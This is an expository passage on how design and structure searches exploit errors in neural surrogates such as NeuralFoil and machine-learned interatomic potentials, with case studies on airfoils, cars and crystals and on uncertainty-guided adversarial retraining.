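Two recent studies used NeuralFoil, a surrogate for the program XFOIL, which calculates the lift and drag of a wing's cross-section. NeuralFoil also returns a confidence value between 0 and 1 that falls as a shape becomes less like the training data.

In *ShapeBench*, Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) used NeuralFoil to search for the wing cross-section with the highest ratio of lift to drag. NeuralFoil's reported average drag error is 0.37% in ordinary smooth flow and 2.0% after the wing stalls. Without constraints, the searches found ratios of 400 to 700 for meaningless shapes, where NeuralFoil's confidence was close to zero. The researchers therefore required a confidence above 0.90 and limited thickness and other properties.

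With those limits, four search methods followed by a local refinement all reached a predicted ratio of about 360. XFOIL gave about 327 for the refined designs, roughly 9% less. The four results are not independent evidence of the size of this gap, because the refinement used NeuralFoil's gradients each time and led to nearly the same score. When the task was to minimise drag over several flight conditions, the gap was at most 2.67%, perhaps because a shape that benefits from an error in one condition gains little in the others.

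Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a small glider's wing and flight path together in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*. They ran one task, landing in a short distance, with and without a limit on confidence. A lower score on this task is better.

| | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 160 | 192 |
| NeuralFoil's confidence | almost 0 | 0.97 |
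| Median error compared with XFOIL | 13%, where XFOIL gave an answer | 3.5% |

The unlimited search found a wing with a predicted 17% reduction in the quantity it was minimizing, but the wing cannot exist because its upper surface crosses the lower one. XFOIL failed to give an answer at 92% of the flight conditions tested. With the limit in place, the search produced real gains. On a task that rewarded long glides, the average distance increased from 24 to 60 metres, as calculated by the researchers using XFOIL data.

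Larger vehicles are harder to check. For a passenger car, every optimiser in *ShapeBench* produced a design with very low predicted drag and an implausible drooping rear. Fazliani and colleagues could not check these designs with the solver used for the original simulations because its commercial licence was restricted. For an aircraft whose body blends into its wings, the searches found designs with a predicted drag of 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.027 for a reference design. The wingspan was so small for the wing's area that, in theory, lift alone should cause more pressure drag than the surrogate predicted. After the researchers excluded such shapes, the searches moved to another edge of the permitted range and found a different implausible design.

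A car study that checked its designs with a solver had a better outcome. In *CANTO*, Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) followed a surrogate's gradients to improve a simplified car body. The new designs had 4.4 to 20.4% less drag than the best designs in the dataset that met the same limits on volume and lift. They confirmed the improvements with the simulation setup that had produced the training data. A surrogate can therefore lead to designs better than any in its training data. It may still overestimate their performance, but this matters less if the engineer relies on the solver's result.

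### Crystal searches that share a mistake

To predict a crystal's structure, a program searches for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy. In *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization*, Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) ran such searches with 12 general-purpose potentials. Each run created about 10,000 structures and used the potential to move the atoms to a nearby energy minimum. They then recalculated a shortlist of the best structures with DFT.

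Most of the potentials found the correct structure for most compounds. When the candidates included the correct structure, the most reliable potentials ranked it first for all ten compounds in the ranking test other than silver perchlorate. The searches also found a structure of a magnesium–boron–carbon compound that is more stable than any previously known, according to every version of DFT the researchers tried.

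All 12 potentials failed on silver perchlorate, assigning lower energies to false structures containing oxygen molecules than to the true structure. For 11 of them, the difference was 157 to 221 meV per atom, and the twelfth was wrong by about 10,000 meV per atom. Typical errors in ranking the structures of the other compounds were between 3 and 22 meV per atom for most potentials. Marcial and colleagues think the training data contain too few examples of molecular oxygen for the potentials to learn that it does not belong in such a solid.

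The potentials differ in design, but many share training data, so they could agree and still be wrong. Recalculating the shortlist with DFT would reveal the false structures but could not find the true one, because none of the searches had shortlisted it.

### Searching for failures before use

A search that finds a surrogate's errors can also supply the data to correct them, as in the attack-driven retraining of neural operators. *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks* (Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to interatomic potentials in a four-step method.

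1. Train several networks on the same data. Where their predictions disagree, at least one must be wrong.
2. Move the atoms of a known molecule along the gradient of the disagreement, weighted by how likely the new shape is at a chosen temperature.
3. Calculate the correct energy and forces for the shapes found.
4. Add them to the training data, retrain the networks and repeat.

The weighting constrains the search, as a perturbation budget would. Without it, the search could push atoms on top of one another, creating shapes that make the networks disagree strongly but that no real molecule would take. At 300 kelvin, a shape that needs an extra 0.5 electronvolts is about 250 million times less likely than one that doesn't, while at 1,000 kelvin it is only about 330 times less likely. A higher temperature therefore lets the search explore more unusual shapes.

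Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues started from few examples and improved predictions outside the original data. Molecular simulations became more stable, and the networks more accurately estimated the energy barrier that a nitrogen-centred molecule must cross to turn inside out. The search also avoided long DFT simulations that would mostly revisit familiar shapes.

Later methods take new training data from the search itself. Pitfield, Christiansen and Hammer (2025), in *Active Δ-learning with universal potentials for global structure optimization*, run DFT calculations on structures found by a search and use the results to train a small correction to the general-purpose potential. The corrected potential then guides the next round. They consider this a robust way to find the most stable structure. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence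 Design* (2026) applies a similar approach to car design, running the solver on more designs near the predicted best one if that prediction is uncertain.

All these methods need a way to recognise unreliable predictions. Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, as the 12 potentials did on silver perchlorate, and a search for disagreement would miss the error. *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) instead trains a separate model to predict the potential's errors, including the largest force error on any single atom, because one badly predicted atom can crash a simulation. But the error model also learns from examples, so it may be unreliable for structures unlike any in its training data.
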